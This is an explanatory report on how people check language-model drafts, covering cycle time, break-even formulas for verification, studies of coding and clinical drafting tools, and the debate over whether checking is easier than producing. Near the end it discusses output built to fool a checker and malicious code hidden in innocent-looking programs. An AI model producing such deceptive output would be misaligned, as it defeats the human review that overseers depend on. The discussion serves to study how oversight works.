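# Generate-and-check loops: how people and language models work together when the model proposes and the person verifies

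## What a generate-and-check loop is

In a generate-and-check loop, also called a generation-verification loop, a language model proposes some output, a person accepts, corrects or rejects it, and the cycle repeats with the next request. Programmers use the loop to write code, and most of the measurements concern them, but a lawyer or doctor who edits a model's draft is using it too.

A programmer who maintains a hotel's booking site asks a model to make the booking form refuse any departure date before the arrival date. A few seconds later, her editor shows the result as a diff, which displays the file with deleted lines in red and new ones in green. She reads the six changed lines and runs the test that covers the form, which passes. Then she notices that the new code also refuses bookings that begin and end on the same day, and the hotel sells day rooms. She rejects the change and asks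 again, this time stating the day-room rule. She reads the second version, adds a test for day rooms, runs both tests and accepts the change.

A *step* is the amount of work the model does between two human checks, here about six lines of code. A *check* is whatever a person does to decide whether the output is good enough to use. Here that includes reading the diff, running the test and remembering the day rooms without a reminder on the screen. *Cycle time* is the time from the request to the decision on its result, including prompting, waiting and checking. If the programmer spent 30 seconds typing, 20 seconds waiting and two minutes reading and testing, her cycle time was 170 seconds. Doubling the model's speed would save her 10 seconds, while halving her checking time would save her 60.

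Steps can be far larger than this. A *coding agent* is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands with little prompting. Given the same request, an agent might change the form, change the server code that stores the booking, run every test in the project and fix whatever broke. The programmer then often receives a *pull request*, a set of proposed code changes that somebody reviews before merging them into the shared codebase. If nobody looked at anything along the way, all of that was one step, however many files the agent changed. The agent saves the programmer time only if she can check and correct the result faster than she could have written it.

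### Karpathy's account

In the talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Andrej Karpathy (2025) said that people now cooperate with AI systems, and that usually the AI generates and the person verifies. He said people should want this loop to "go as fast as possible", since a faster loop gets more work done.

The advice assumes that models are unevenly fallible. Karpathy pointed to models of the time that were superhuman at some kinds of problem yet output that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. That example is dated, but the unevenness still matters for checking, because a person who sees that a model got the hard part of a task right cannot conclude that it got the easy part right too. Karpathy also described a half-hour ride around Palo Alto that a friend at Waymo gave him in 2013. Nobody had to intervene, and he came away thinking that self-driving was imminent. Twelve years later, engineers were still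 working on it, and people still stood by to help many of the cars remotely. *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025), an annotated set of the slides, records the lesson in code: "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". The hotel's first diff was a demo in this sense, because it worked on the case that the test covered.

Karpathy named two ways to speed up the loop, one of which is to make checking easier. He said that reading text is slow and tiring, whereas people take in pictures quickly, so a good interface lets the person look instead of read. His example was a red-and-green diff, which the programmer can accept or reject with a single keystroke instead of typing out a verdict. Perplexity, a search product built on language models, also makes checking easier by listing its sources, which a reader can open to see whether they support the answer.

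The other way is to keep the model "on the leash", which means asking for small and concrete things. A very long diff was of little use to him even if it arrived instantly, because he remained the bottleneck. He still had to make sure that it did what he wanted and introduced no bugs or security holes. In his own work he made one small, concrete change at a time. A vague request tends to produce something other than what the person had in mind, so the check fails and the person has to ask again. Writing a more precise request takes longer but raises the chance that the output passes.

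A simple calculation shows roughly how much extra time that could be worth. If each attempt passes the check with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected number of cycles is 1/*p*. At *p* = 0.5, the hotel programmer needs two cycles on average, or 340 seconds. If a more careful request raises *p* to 0.8, she needs 1.25 cycles, and she could spend up to about 100 more seconds on each request before losing the advantage. Real attempts are not independent, since the programmer usually learns from a failed one what to add, so the calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of careful prompting. Some extra time still seems worthwhile. Karpathy offered no measurements for either remedy; he was reporting his own habits, which he said he was still developing.

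He also wanted products to have an "autonomy slider", a control that sets how much the model may do before the user checks its work. In Cursor, a code editor built around language models, the lowest setting completes the text the programmer is typing. One keyboard shortcut changes a passage she has selected, another changes the whole file, and a third lets the model make changes anywhere in the codebase. The programmer picks a setting based on the task's complexity. Perplexity's version runs from a quick search to a "deep research" mode that returns results after ten minutes.

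The slider sets the size of each step. Moving it towards autonomy gives the person more to check at each step, but does not by itself change how fast she can check. Karpathy expected users to move the slider towards autonomy over roughly a decade, but he moved his own much faster. By December 2025 he was delegating about 80% of his coding to agents, according to Analytics Drift's *Karpathy Declares Vibe Coding Obsolete, Introduces Agentic Engineering*.

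### Two forerunners

The division of labour is much older than language models. In 1957 the American psychologist J.C.R. Licklider tried to keep track of how he spent his working hours. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he had to compare six experiments on how background noise affects the intelligibility of speech, but no two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way. He spent several hours calculating to put the data into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer.

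He studied only himself and admitted that the sample was inadequate, but the proposal he drew from it is recognisably a generate-and-check loop. Computers would do the routine work between decisions, and people would set the goals, define the criteria and "serve as evaluators" of what the machine produced.

Licklider also saw why cycle time matters. He asked his readers to imagine directing a battle with the computers of the day. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate the result. The commander gets twenty feet of paper covered in numbers that only suggest a tactic worth simulating, and by then the battle is over. Computing takes less than six minutes of a cycle that lasts about a week, so a faster computer would not help him.

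Licklider's few seconds are a poor guide to how long checking takes today. He spent them seeing what the comparison meant, and he had little reason to doubt calculations whose every step someone had specified. The hotel programmer has to ask whether the model's output is correct at all. Licklider's own paper helps explain the difference. Instructions to computers, he wrote, "specify courses", while instructions to human beings specify goals. A request to a language model specifies a goal, so the person has to find out afterwards which course the model took, or at least what result it reached. The day rooms were lost because the programmer had stated what she wanted and the model filled in the rest.

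Four decades later, in 1999, Horvitz turned the idea into rules for designers in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software may start an action and the other may take it up. Several of the twelve principles concern what happens when the software guesses wrong. Designers should limit the trouble a poor guess causes, for instance by giving users a natural gesture for turning an offer down. They should assume that users will often want to complete or refine a result. When the software is uncertain, it should do less but do it correctly, so that users have little to undo.

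Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, illustrated the principles with LookOut, a program that scanned incoming email for signs of a meeting. If it found a date and a time, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could edit and then save. If it found only a vague phrase, it opened the calendar at the most likely day, week or month and left the rest to the user. Even a wrong guess usually left the user near the right place in the calendar. LookOut is an example of a generate-and-check loop outside programming, in which the program proposes one appointment at a time and the user checks it.

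Horvitz also worked out when such a program should offer anything. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the service, given the text of the email. Let *b* be the gain from acting, compared with doing nothing, when she does want it, and *c* the loss from acting when she does not. Acting and doing nothing then have the same expected value at the threshold

*p\** = *c* / (*b* + *c*)

and the program should act only when *p* is higher. If a wanted appointment is worth four times what an unwanted one costs, the threshold is one in five. If a simpler way of dismissing the offer halves that cost, the threshold falls to one in nine, and the program can afford to make many more wrong offers. Easy rejection therefore does more than save the user's patience, since it widens the range of things worth proposing.

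The calculation covers offers that the user does not want, but not an offer that she wants and saves without noticing a mistake in it, such as an appointment on the wrong Tuesday. That mistake is a *missed error*, a fault in the output that passes the check. This omission matters more now than it did then. People who use a language model have generally just asked for the draft in front of them, so unwanted offers cause them less trouble than missed errors do.

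A clinician who edits a drafted reply to a patient's message is in this position. She wants the draft, but she can't check it with a test like the programmer's, and a red-and-green display of changes would show her little because the whole reply is new. She checks the draft by reading it against the patient's record and what she knows of the patient. If the draft gives last year's dose in a confident, courteous sentence, she can't detect the error from the wording alone.

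### What the loop is not

People also judge model output when developers train a model on human ratings. Raters score or compare answers, and developers use the results to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A check differs from a rating because it decides whether someone uses the answer, which a rating need not do, and it can leave the model unchanged. Karpathy writes, in a post that Wang reproduces, that training changes parameters, while a model in use has only a short-term memory, the text it is currently working with. The hotel programmer's rejection therefore applied to only one diff, and the same mistake may come back in a new session unless she has written the rule down where the model will read it or put it in a test.

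A single user action can both check a proposal and provide training data. The part of LookOut that estimated whether a user wanted an appointment was trained on how that user handled email, so anything she did with a message could also become training data. Her action still counted as a check whenever it determined what happened to the appointment on the screen.

A coding agent that runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again is also generating and verifying, and programmers call that a loop too. But no person takes part in it, so this report counts it as activity inside a single step. Such self-checking can improve what reaches the person and may spare her the obvious failures, but she still makes the decision. The first version of the booking form passed its test, and an agent running the same test would have reported success, because nothing in the code indicated what the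 programmer knew, that the hotel sells day rooms. A second model reviewing the first one's work would also have lacked this information unless somebody had provided it.

It is less clear whether a single sign-off at the end of a project counts as a loop, since a person does take part. Strictly speaking, it is one very large step followed by one check, but the person has no chance to steer the work along the way. If an agent misreads a requirement on the first day and builds on the misreading for three weeks, the person at the end can accept the result or have much of it redone, which may be so expensive that she does not seriously consider it. In a loop, a rejection discards only one small step, and the next request can take account of what went wrong.

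It is therefore fair to call a process a generate-and-check loop if the person can still reject the model's work easily enough to change what it makes next. A short pull request that a colleague sends back within the hour meets this test, but reviewing one that holds three weeks of an agent's work is closer to a sign-off.

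## When checking a draft is faster than doing the work

Suppose the hotel programmer's next change would take her half an hour to write. She can write it, or she can ask the model for a draft, check it, and write the change herself only if the draft is wrong. Let *H* be the time the job takes by hand, *p* the time she spends prompting and waiting, *c* the time she spends checking and *q* the probability that the draft is right. (In the earlier calculations *p* stood for a probability. Here it is a number of minutes.)

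She spends *p* and *c* whatever happens, and with probability 1 − *q* she spends *H* as well, so her expected time is

*p* + *c* + (1 − *q*)*H*

The loop pays only if this is less than *H*, which rearranges to

*c* < *qH* − *p*

If *H* = 30, *p* = 3, *c* = 6 and *q* = 0.7, her expected time is 3 + 6 + 9 = 18 minutes, which saves her 12. The check alone could take up to 0.7 × 30 − 3 = 18 minutes before she stopped saving time. All the numbers for this programmer are illustrative.

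The same inequality gives the lowest *q* she can accept, which is (*p* + *c*)/*H*, or 0.3. A model that is wrong more often than not can therefore still save her time, provided she spots its errors quickly. Even a model that was never wrong would leave her with nine minutes of prompting, waiting and checking, so she could never work much more than three times as fast as by hand. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, compares this ceiling to Amdahl's law in computer design, under which the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the speed-up of the whole.

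The formula understates the time the model saves by assuming that the programmer starts again whenever a draft is wrong. A wrong draft is often nearly right, and if she could repair it in 10 minutes, her expected time would fall to 12 minutes. The formula also overstates the savings by assuming that she gives up on the model after one failed draft, which people often don't do.

### OpenAI's estimate for professional work

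In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used the same formula to estimate how much time models could save professionals. Experienced people in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work. Other professionals then compared models' deliverables with those of human experts, with no labels showing which was which.

The researchers estimated each term for 220 of these tasks. Experts reported that a task took 404 minutes by hand on average. Graders spent an average of 109 minutes assessing a deliverable (*c*). GPT-5 took four or five minutes to produce one (*p*), and its win rate against the human experts was 39% (*q*). Trying GPT-5 once and redoing the failures by hand takes about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, so an expert with GPT-5 would work 1.12 times as fast as one without it.

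| Model | Win rate | Speed-up with no review | One try, then redo by hand | Retry until satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

With these review times, the break-even win rate is about 28%. GPT-4o's win rate is well below that, so using it slows the expert down, while o4-mini's is barely above it. The same threshold determines whether retrying after a failure saves time, because each attempt takes another round of waiting and reviewing and has the same chance of saving the expert the 404 minutes of work. Retrying therefore makes GPT-4o's result worse and GPT-5's better. Patwardhan and colleagues think this calculation is too pessimistic about the models, because a professional would adjust the prompt after a failure and review faster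 the second time.

All four models are now old, and a better one would score higher. But if review still took 109 minutes, a model that won 80% of comparisons would make the expert only about 2.1 times as fast. Lijo calculates that review time limits GPT-5's speed-up to 3.6 times, however good its output. He contrasts this with OpenAI's claim, when it announced the benchmark, that frontier models are "roughly 100x faster" than industry experts, a figure that excludes the time spent checking.

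I would not lean on the 1.12 either, for reasons that pull in both directions.

A draft that loses to the human's work can still be usable. When other experts rated the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, they most often called them acceptable but weaker than the human's, and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the professional redid only those, she would be a little over twice as fast, according to the formula. But the estimate leaves out the time it takes to write the prompt. The tasks came with full instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to less than half their length. Win rates also fell as tasks grew longer, so drafts were least likely to be good enough on the jobs where they could save the most time.

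### When the check can fail

So far, the programmer has caught every bad draft. Let *d* be the probability that her check catches one, and let *L* be what a missed error costs, in minutes of somebody's time. Her expected total is now

*p* + *c* + (1 − *q*)(*dH* + (1 − *d*)*L*)

If she catches 60% of bad drafts and each missed error adds two hours, the total is 28.8 minutes, and most of the 12-minute saving is gone. If she skips the check, *c* and *d* are both zero, so the total is *p* + (1 − *q*)*L*.

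| Expected minutes | Missed error costs 120 | Missed error costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 30 | 30 |
| Draft, with a check | 28.8 | 19.2 |
| Draft, no check | 39 | 15 |

When a missed error costs only 40 minutes, checking wastes her time. The check costs *c* on every draft, and in a fraction (1 − *q*)*d* of cases it replaces a loss of *L* with a redo of *H*. It is therefore worth doing only if

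*c* < (1 − *q*)*d*(*L* − *H*)

At *L* = 120, the right-hand side is 16.2 minutes, well above the six she spends. At *L* = 40, it is 1.8 minutes, which is below six. The two sides are equal when *L*, the time lost to a missed error, is a little over an hour.

The formula leaves out false alarms, in which she rejects a good draft. If she rejected one good draft in ten, redoing the work would add 2.1 minutes, and working by hand would be faster at *L* = 120. The formula also leaves out faults in her own code. If one in twenty of her hand-written changes contained a fault that lost her 120 minutes, working by hand would take 36 minutes on average and the loop about 30. Either correction is larger than the 1.2-minute difference between the loop and working by hand in the table, so she can conclude very little from that difference.

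People rarely know *L*, the time lost to a missed error, so Lijo suggests calculating the value above which the tool stops saving time overall. This break-even value is the time the tool saves per task divided by the extra errors it lets through per task. Without a check, the programmer spends three minutes instead of 30 and lets through 0.3 errors per task, so the break-even value is 27/0.3 = 90 minutes. With the check, it rises to 130 minutes. She then has to judge only whether a missed error would take more or less time than that, which is easier than estimating *L* exactly.

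Comparing only working time favours whoever checks least. Lijo imagines two analysts who each get a model's draft of a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, accepts it without checking and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst looks far more productive, but any errors in the draft are passed on to whoever uses the figures.

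### How long to check

The programmer can also choose how long her check lasts. Lijo treats checking as a search, borrowing from the theory of how to look for hidden objects. If a fault is there, the chance that she has not yet found it shrinks exponentially with time, and *k* is the average number of minutes she needs to find it. Another minute of checking pays as long as the probability that an unfound fault remains, multiplied by the chance of finding it in that minute (1/*k*) and by the saving from finding it (*L* − *H*), is greater than one minute. She should therefore stop when the probability of an unfound fault has fallen to

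*k* / (*L* − *H*)

Catching 60% of faults in six minutes corresponds to a *k* of about 6.5. With *L* = 120, she should stop checking when about 7% of drafts still contain a fault, which takes a little over nine minutes. If a better model halves the share of bad drafts from 30% to 15%, she should stop after less than five minutes. About 7% of drafts will still contain a fault, because that threshold does not depend on the model. As Lijo points out, a better model makes the work faster but does not make the results cleaner. This changes once fewer than 7% of drafts are bad to begin with. She should then stop checking altogether, and further improvements to the model will reduce the number of missed errors.

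The exact result depends on the exponential curve. With other curves that Lijo tried, the share of missed errors drifted as the model improved. But for any curve, someone who overestimates the model will check no longer than she should, and will miss at least as many errors as she would with an accurate estimate. In a small experiment, Lijo told an AI reviewer that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it really did. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment included no people, who may respond differently to such information.

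When a checker misses an error, other people often lose time too. Suppose that a missed error takes up 40 minutes of the programmer's time and 80 minutes of the hotel staff's. If she counts only her own time, skipping the check takes 15 minutes and checking takes 19.2, so she skips it. But checking is faster when everyone's time is counted, at 28.8 minutes rather than 39.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this split mathematically. A worker decides how much to delegate and how carefully to check by weighing her effort against her own gains and losses, while her employer values success and failure differently. Workers who are good at spotting errors become more valuable to the employer once they have AI. Those who are bad at it may delegate more and check less, which can leave the employer worse off than before, even though everyone judges the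 AI's reliability correctly. In the model, the worker's payoff is linear in the share of work she delegates, so her best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing, and a slight difference in checking ability can switch her from one to the other. This is a theoretical result, but it gives employers a reason to care about who bears *L* as well as how large it is.

### Where the time goes

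The first measurements of these quantities used tools much simpler than today's agents. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied the GitHub Copilot of August 2022, which suggested code whenever a programmer paused while typing. In the study, 21 programmers did short coding tasks, which took about 12 minutes on average, then watched recordings of their sessions and labeled what they had been doing in each segment.

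The programmers spent 22.4% of their time verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity. Writing new code took 14%, and waiting for suggestions took 4.2%. All activities that existed only because of Copilot, including writing prompts and editing its suggestions, took 51.5% of session time.

Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion before checking it, to read it with colour highlighting or to see where a series of one-line suggestions was heading. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had verified first, though some of that gap probably reflects unfinished code rather than bad code. A measurement of *c* that stops when the programmer accepts the code misses any later checking. When Mozannar and colleagues included the time spent afterwards, average verification time for the suggestions that programmers had put off checking rose from about 3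 seconds to 15.

Seventeen of the 21 participants agreed that Copilot had helped them finish faster, but we can't confirm this from the study because nobody did the tasks without Copilot. A programmer who spends half her session on Copilot may save or lose time, depending on how long the work would have taken without it.

### Drafted replies to patients

Doctors' replies to patients are a hard case for the loop because they take little time to write. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) studied a system at UC San Diego Health that drafted replies inside the health record. They randomly assigned 52 volunteers to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, and also compared them with 70 colleagues who received no drafts. Before the drafts arrived, the volunteers typically spent about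 25 seconds reading a message and 70 seconds replying.

Across 10,679 replies, physicians spent 21.8% more time reading when they had drafts, presumably because they had two texts to read. They spent 5.9% less time replying, a difference that could be due to chance. Their replies were also 17.9% longer, and some physicians liked the drafts' warmer tone, so patients may have benefited in ways other than time saved.

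At a Dutch academic hospital, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, found a similar tradeoff. Physicians who started from a blank reply began writing after a median of 34 seconds and wrote for 88 seconds. Those who used a draft and kept at least a tenth of it began after 53 seconds and wrote for 74 seconds. There was no real difference in total time, which was 157 seconds for the first group and 153 seconds for the second.

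The 153-second figure covers only the drafts that worked, and physicians kept that much of the draft in only 227 of 919 messages. In another 302, they opened the draft and discarded nearly all of it, with a median total time of 171 seconds. They spent time reading the draft and then wrote the reply anyway, which the term (1 − *q*)*H* represents. The physicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages in each group may have differed in difficulty. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of such drafts, describes the measured time savings as inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

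### METR's trials with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether AI saves programmers time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether the developer could use AI. Most of those who used it worked in Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

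Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and even afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They were estimating their own work on projects they knew very well, which suggests that applying the formula by feel may be unreliable.

Slow checking explains only part of the slowdown. From screen recordings, the researchers found that developers with AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. On a task that took 119 minutes instead of 100, that would be about 11 minutes of review and five of waiting. Those 16 minutes are fewer than the 19 lost, and the extra time must also have offset what developers saved by writing less code themselves. They also spent time prompting, and were idle for somewhat more of their time than when they worked without AI.

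Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the drafts generated in Cursor, and when they rejected one, they either tried another prompt or gave up. One developer reported wasting at least an hour on an issue before reverting everything and solving it without AI. The single-try formula doesn't include that hour. Even when developers accepted code, 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to it.

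These developers were also fast without help. Suppose an expert could make the hotel programmer's change in 12 minutes instead of 30, with everything else unchanged. The longest check worth doing would then be 0.7 × 12 − 3 = 5.4 minutes, so the six-minute check that saved the programmer 12 minutes would slow the expert down. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best. One developer, who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes), thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. In an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers with Copilot finished 56% faster, but they were building a basic web server from scratch and had automatic tests to check whether it worked.

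The trial's average slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and the effect varied a great deal around that average. Lijo reanalysed the data and got a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the type of average. Because each developer did each task only once, with or without AI, he could establish only that AI had helped on between 3% and 82% of the tasks. Unlike the studies of patient messages, the trial timed the changes developers made after colleagues had reviewed their work, so it counts at least some of the time lost to errors that the first check missed.

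The tools have changed a great deal since then, so METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

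METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because the trial left out some developers and tasks. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

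The missing developers and tasks were probably those that gained most from AI, so METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger than its estimates, and that developers in early 2026 were probably faster with AI than they had been a year earlier. It does not claim to know by how much. Measuring time had also become harder, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran and then found it difficult to say how long either task had taken.

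## Why checking can be easier than producing, and when it is not

The break-even formula assumes the programmer already knows *c*, the time a check takes. Whether *c* is small compared with *H*, the time the job takes by hand, depends largely on the task. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. *Asymmetry of verification* is this difference in effort.

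### From a Sudoku to a diet

Solving a Sudoku means trying many candidates against constraints that interact. Checking a finished grid only means looking for repeated digits in nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and confirming that the printed clues are unchanged. A careful check catches every error. John D. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives a more extreme example. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second.

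Wei's next example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which any layperson can quickly check. This holds only for what the layperson can see, such as whether photos load, and not for whether the site stores passwords safely. Tom Cunningham's *LLM verification* (2025) distinguishes more carefully between checking whether code passes a specific test, which is easy, and checking whether it fulfils its specification, which is hard. Mathematical proofs also differ in how easily they can be checked, since a computer can check a proof written in a formal language, but a proof written for human readers needs a person who can follow it.

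Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it, because the obvious way to check is to add them again. Here *c* equals *H*, so the loop can't save time even if the draft is certain to be right. Wei puts some data-processing programs in the same group, since following someone else's code can take as long as writing one's own.

Other tasks take longer to check than to produce. Wei gives the examples of fact-checking every statement in an essay and testing a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which takes years. He cites Brandolini's law, an internet adage that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it.

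However, the essay example compares a careful check with careless writing. A person who needs an accurate essay would have to look up the facts if she wrote it herself, so *H* should include that time too. With a model's draft, she looks them up afterwards, possibly without knowing where a claim came from. The draft then saves her the time of composing but little of the research time. This is a much smaller saving than the model's speed suggests, but it isn't necessarily a loss.

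Preparation can make a task easier to check. With an answer key, anyone can check the answer to a competition maths problem at a glance. With enough test cases, a programmer can check code without reading it, which is how Leetcode, a site of programming exercises, judges submissions. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. Wei gives the example of asking for the name of a Dutch footballer. With a list of famous ones, a person can confirm many answers, but not the obscure ones.

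Somebody has to spend time on the preparation. If the hotel programmer spends an hour writing tests that cut each later check from six minutes to two, she recovers the hour after 15 drafts. A model could write the tests for her, but they would mean little until she had checked that they match what she wants, as Keles (2025) argues in *Verifiability is the Limit*.

### Verifier's law

Wei is mainly interested in what the asymmetry implies for training. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and he predicts that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He reasons that training by trial and error requires judging each attempt, so a model can learn more when those judgments are quick and accurate. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable in this sense. Most of them also matter to a person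 checking drafts at work, though not always for the same reason.

| Property | In training | For a person at work |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees which solutions are good | She and the people who use the result want the same thing |
| Fast to verify | A check takes seconds | *c* is small |
| Scalable to verify | Many checks can run at once | She gains only where software does the checking |
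| Low noise | The verdict closely tracks quality | She misses few errors and rejects few good drafts |
| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions | It helps her choose between drafts, but she can accept one without it |

Wei's evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of them. He also says that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. That weakens the evidence, because it leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for testing whether AI does worse on them. Factoring is a problem for the broad version of the law. In *Verification is Not the Silver Bullet*, Keles (2025) points out that anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying, but a wrong guess gives no information about how wrong it is, so a model can't use it to improve. Wei's fifth property covers this case,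 but his slogan omits that property.

If the law is roughly right, models will improve fastest at whatever software can verify, and the faults left for people to catch will increasingly be those that no automatic check covers, such as the missing rule about day rooms.

### Supervising work that one could not do as fast

People often supervise work that they could not do as quickly, or at all, which suggests that checking can be easier than producing. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, makes this argument in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where he calls the principle "evaluation is easier than generation". People are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large body of code, but if a second model points to a possible bug, they can decide whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it.

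The argument that checking is easier than producing applies to ordinary work with a model only if four conditions hold. The checker has to know the standard in advance, be able to see the faults in the output, and be able to judge the work without rebuilding the understanding that went into it. The model also must not have been trained to make its output look right. All four conditions hold for a Sudoku, but each fails for some office work.

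The hotel programmer began checking without a complete standard. She remembered the day rooms only while reading the diff, so part of her check was working out what she wanted.

A vague standard is sometimes harmless. Cunningham's examples of easy checks include whether a joke is funny and whether an image looks good. A person can judge these without a definition because her own judgement is the standard. Checking takes more work when the answer depends on facts about the outside world. The clinician can judge the tone of a drafted reply herself, but she has to look up the dose. If someone else will use the work, their needs are also among those outside facts.

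The programmer could try to define what counts as correct beforehand by writing down everything the code must do. For a simple form, that might take ten minutes. For a larger program, a complete specification can take as long to write as the code, so she has only moved the work from checking the code to writing the request.

### Wentworth's objection and the replies

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argues that checking is not generally easier than producing. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he traces the opposite intuition to NP, which is roughly the class of computing problems whose solutions are easy to check. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems in NP are hard to solve. But since NP includes only problems that are easy to check, this belief amounts to saying that checking is easier than producing for some of those problems. Wentworth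 finds this much less impressive than the claim that checking is easier in general.

His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints a word and ends, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

One commenter replied that people get the intuition that checking is easier from daily life, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. The commenter also thought that Wentworth's example depended on borderline cases. A checker doesn't have to settle every case, because she can reject anything unclear and ask again. Suppose she asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.000001 inches. She would need extremely precise instruments to check it, but she can ask for a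 taller pile instead. If she asks for a program that halts and gets one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, she can reject that too.

Another reply adds that whoever produces the solution should have to support it. The thread's example of a semiprime, a number that is the product of two primes, shows why. Making a semiprime is easy, but confirming that a large number is one is very hard because it requires factoring the number. Whoever made the number already knows the factors, and if they provide them, a computer can quickly multiply them and test that each is prime. In office work, providing a source for each figure similarly makes the figures easier to check.

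Wentworth answered that checking gets hard when someone is trying to fool the checker, or might as well be. An adversary would look for output that seems perfectly clear but is wrong, and asking again doesn't help with that. He said reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch everything, and that if missing a problem meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The commenter replied that by that standard nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI needs only a "meaningful probability of being caught".

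They also disagreed about how common hidden faults are. The commenter asked for an example of software with a security hole that people would struggle to confirm even after someone pointed it out. Wentworth answered that people would mostly not notice such holes if they existed, so a lack of known examples proves little. The commenter suggested searching instead for faults that take one hour or ten to recognise, since people could find those if they existed. The commenter had also looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

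Another participant noticed that confirming a reported fault is usually easy, but confirming that no faults remain is much harder, and fixing reported faults one by one does not show that none are left. This also applies to Leike's example, so the second model is more useful to the programmer when it reports bugs than when it reports none.

For someone at work, the commenter's remedy is good within limits. Rejecting a tangled draft takes one more cycle, and the next version may be easier to read. This would not have helped the hotel programmer, because her diff was six clear lines and the fault was a missing rule. A meaningful chance of catching errors is also not always enough. In the earlier calculation, she caught 60% of bad drafts, but each missed error took two hours, so she was barely faster than by hand.

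Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which compares his outlook with that of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. If checking were generally easy, he writes, delegation would be viable "in some deep, general sense". He doubts that it is, and his examples are the keyboard, desk and refrigerator in his own house. A buyer can't see every flaw in a refrigerator, but she would find building one far harder than checking it. When checking is hard but still much easier than producing, delegating saves time while leaving faults in the result, and how much that matters depends on how much harm the faults do.

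### Judging work without understanding it

A person can judge some work by what it does. She can check a web page by looking at it, as Keles notes, but to check a web server she has to send it test inputs and compare the results with what she expected. Either way she can skip the code, but she learns only about the cases she tries. To rule out errors in the others, she has to follow the reasoning, as with Wei's data-processing program.

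Knowing the work well makes it easier to follow a model's draft, but also easier to do the work without one. The developers in METR's first trial understood their projects better than almost anyone, and they still took longer with AI. Someone without that knowledge has more to gain from a draft but is less able to judge it.

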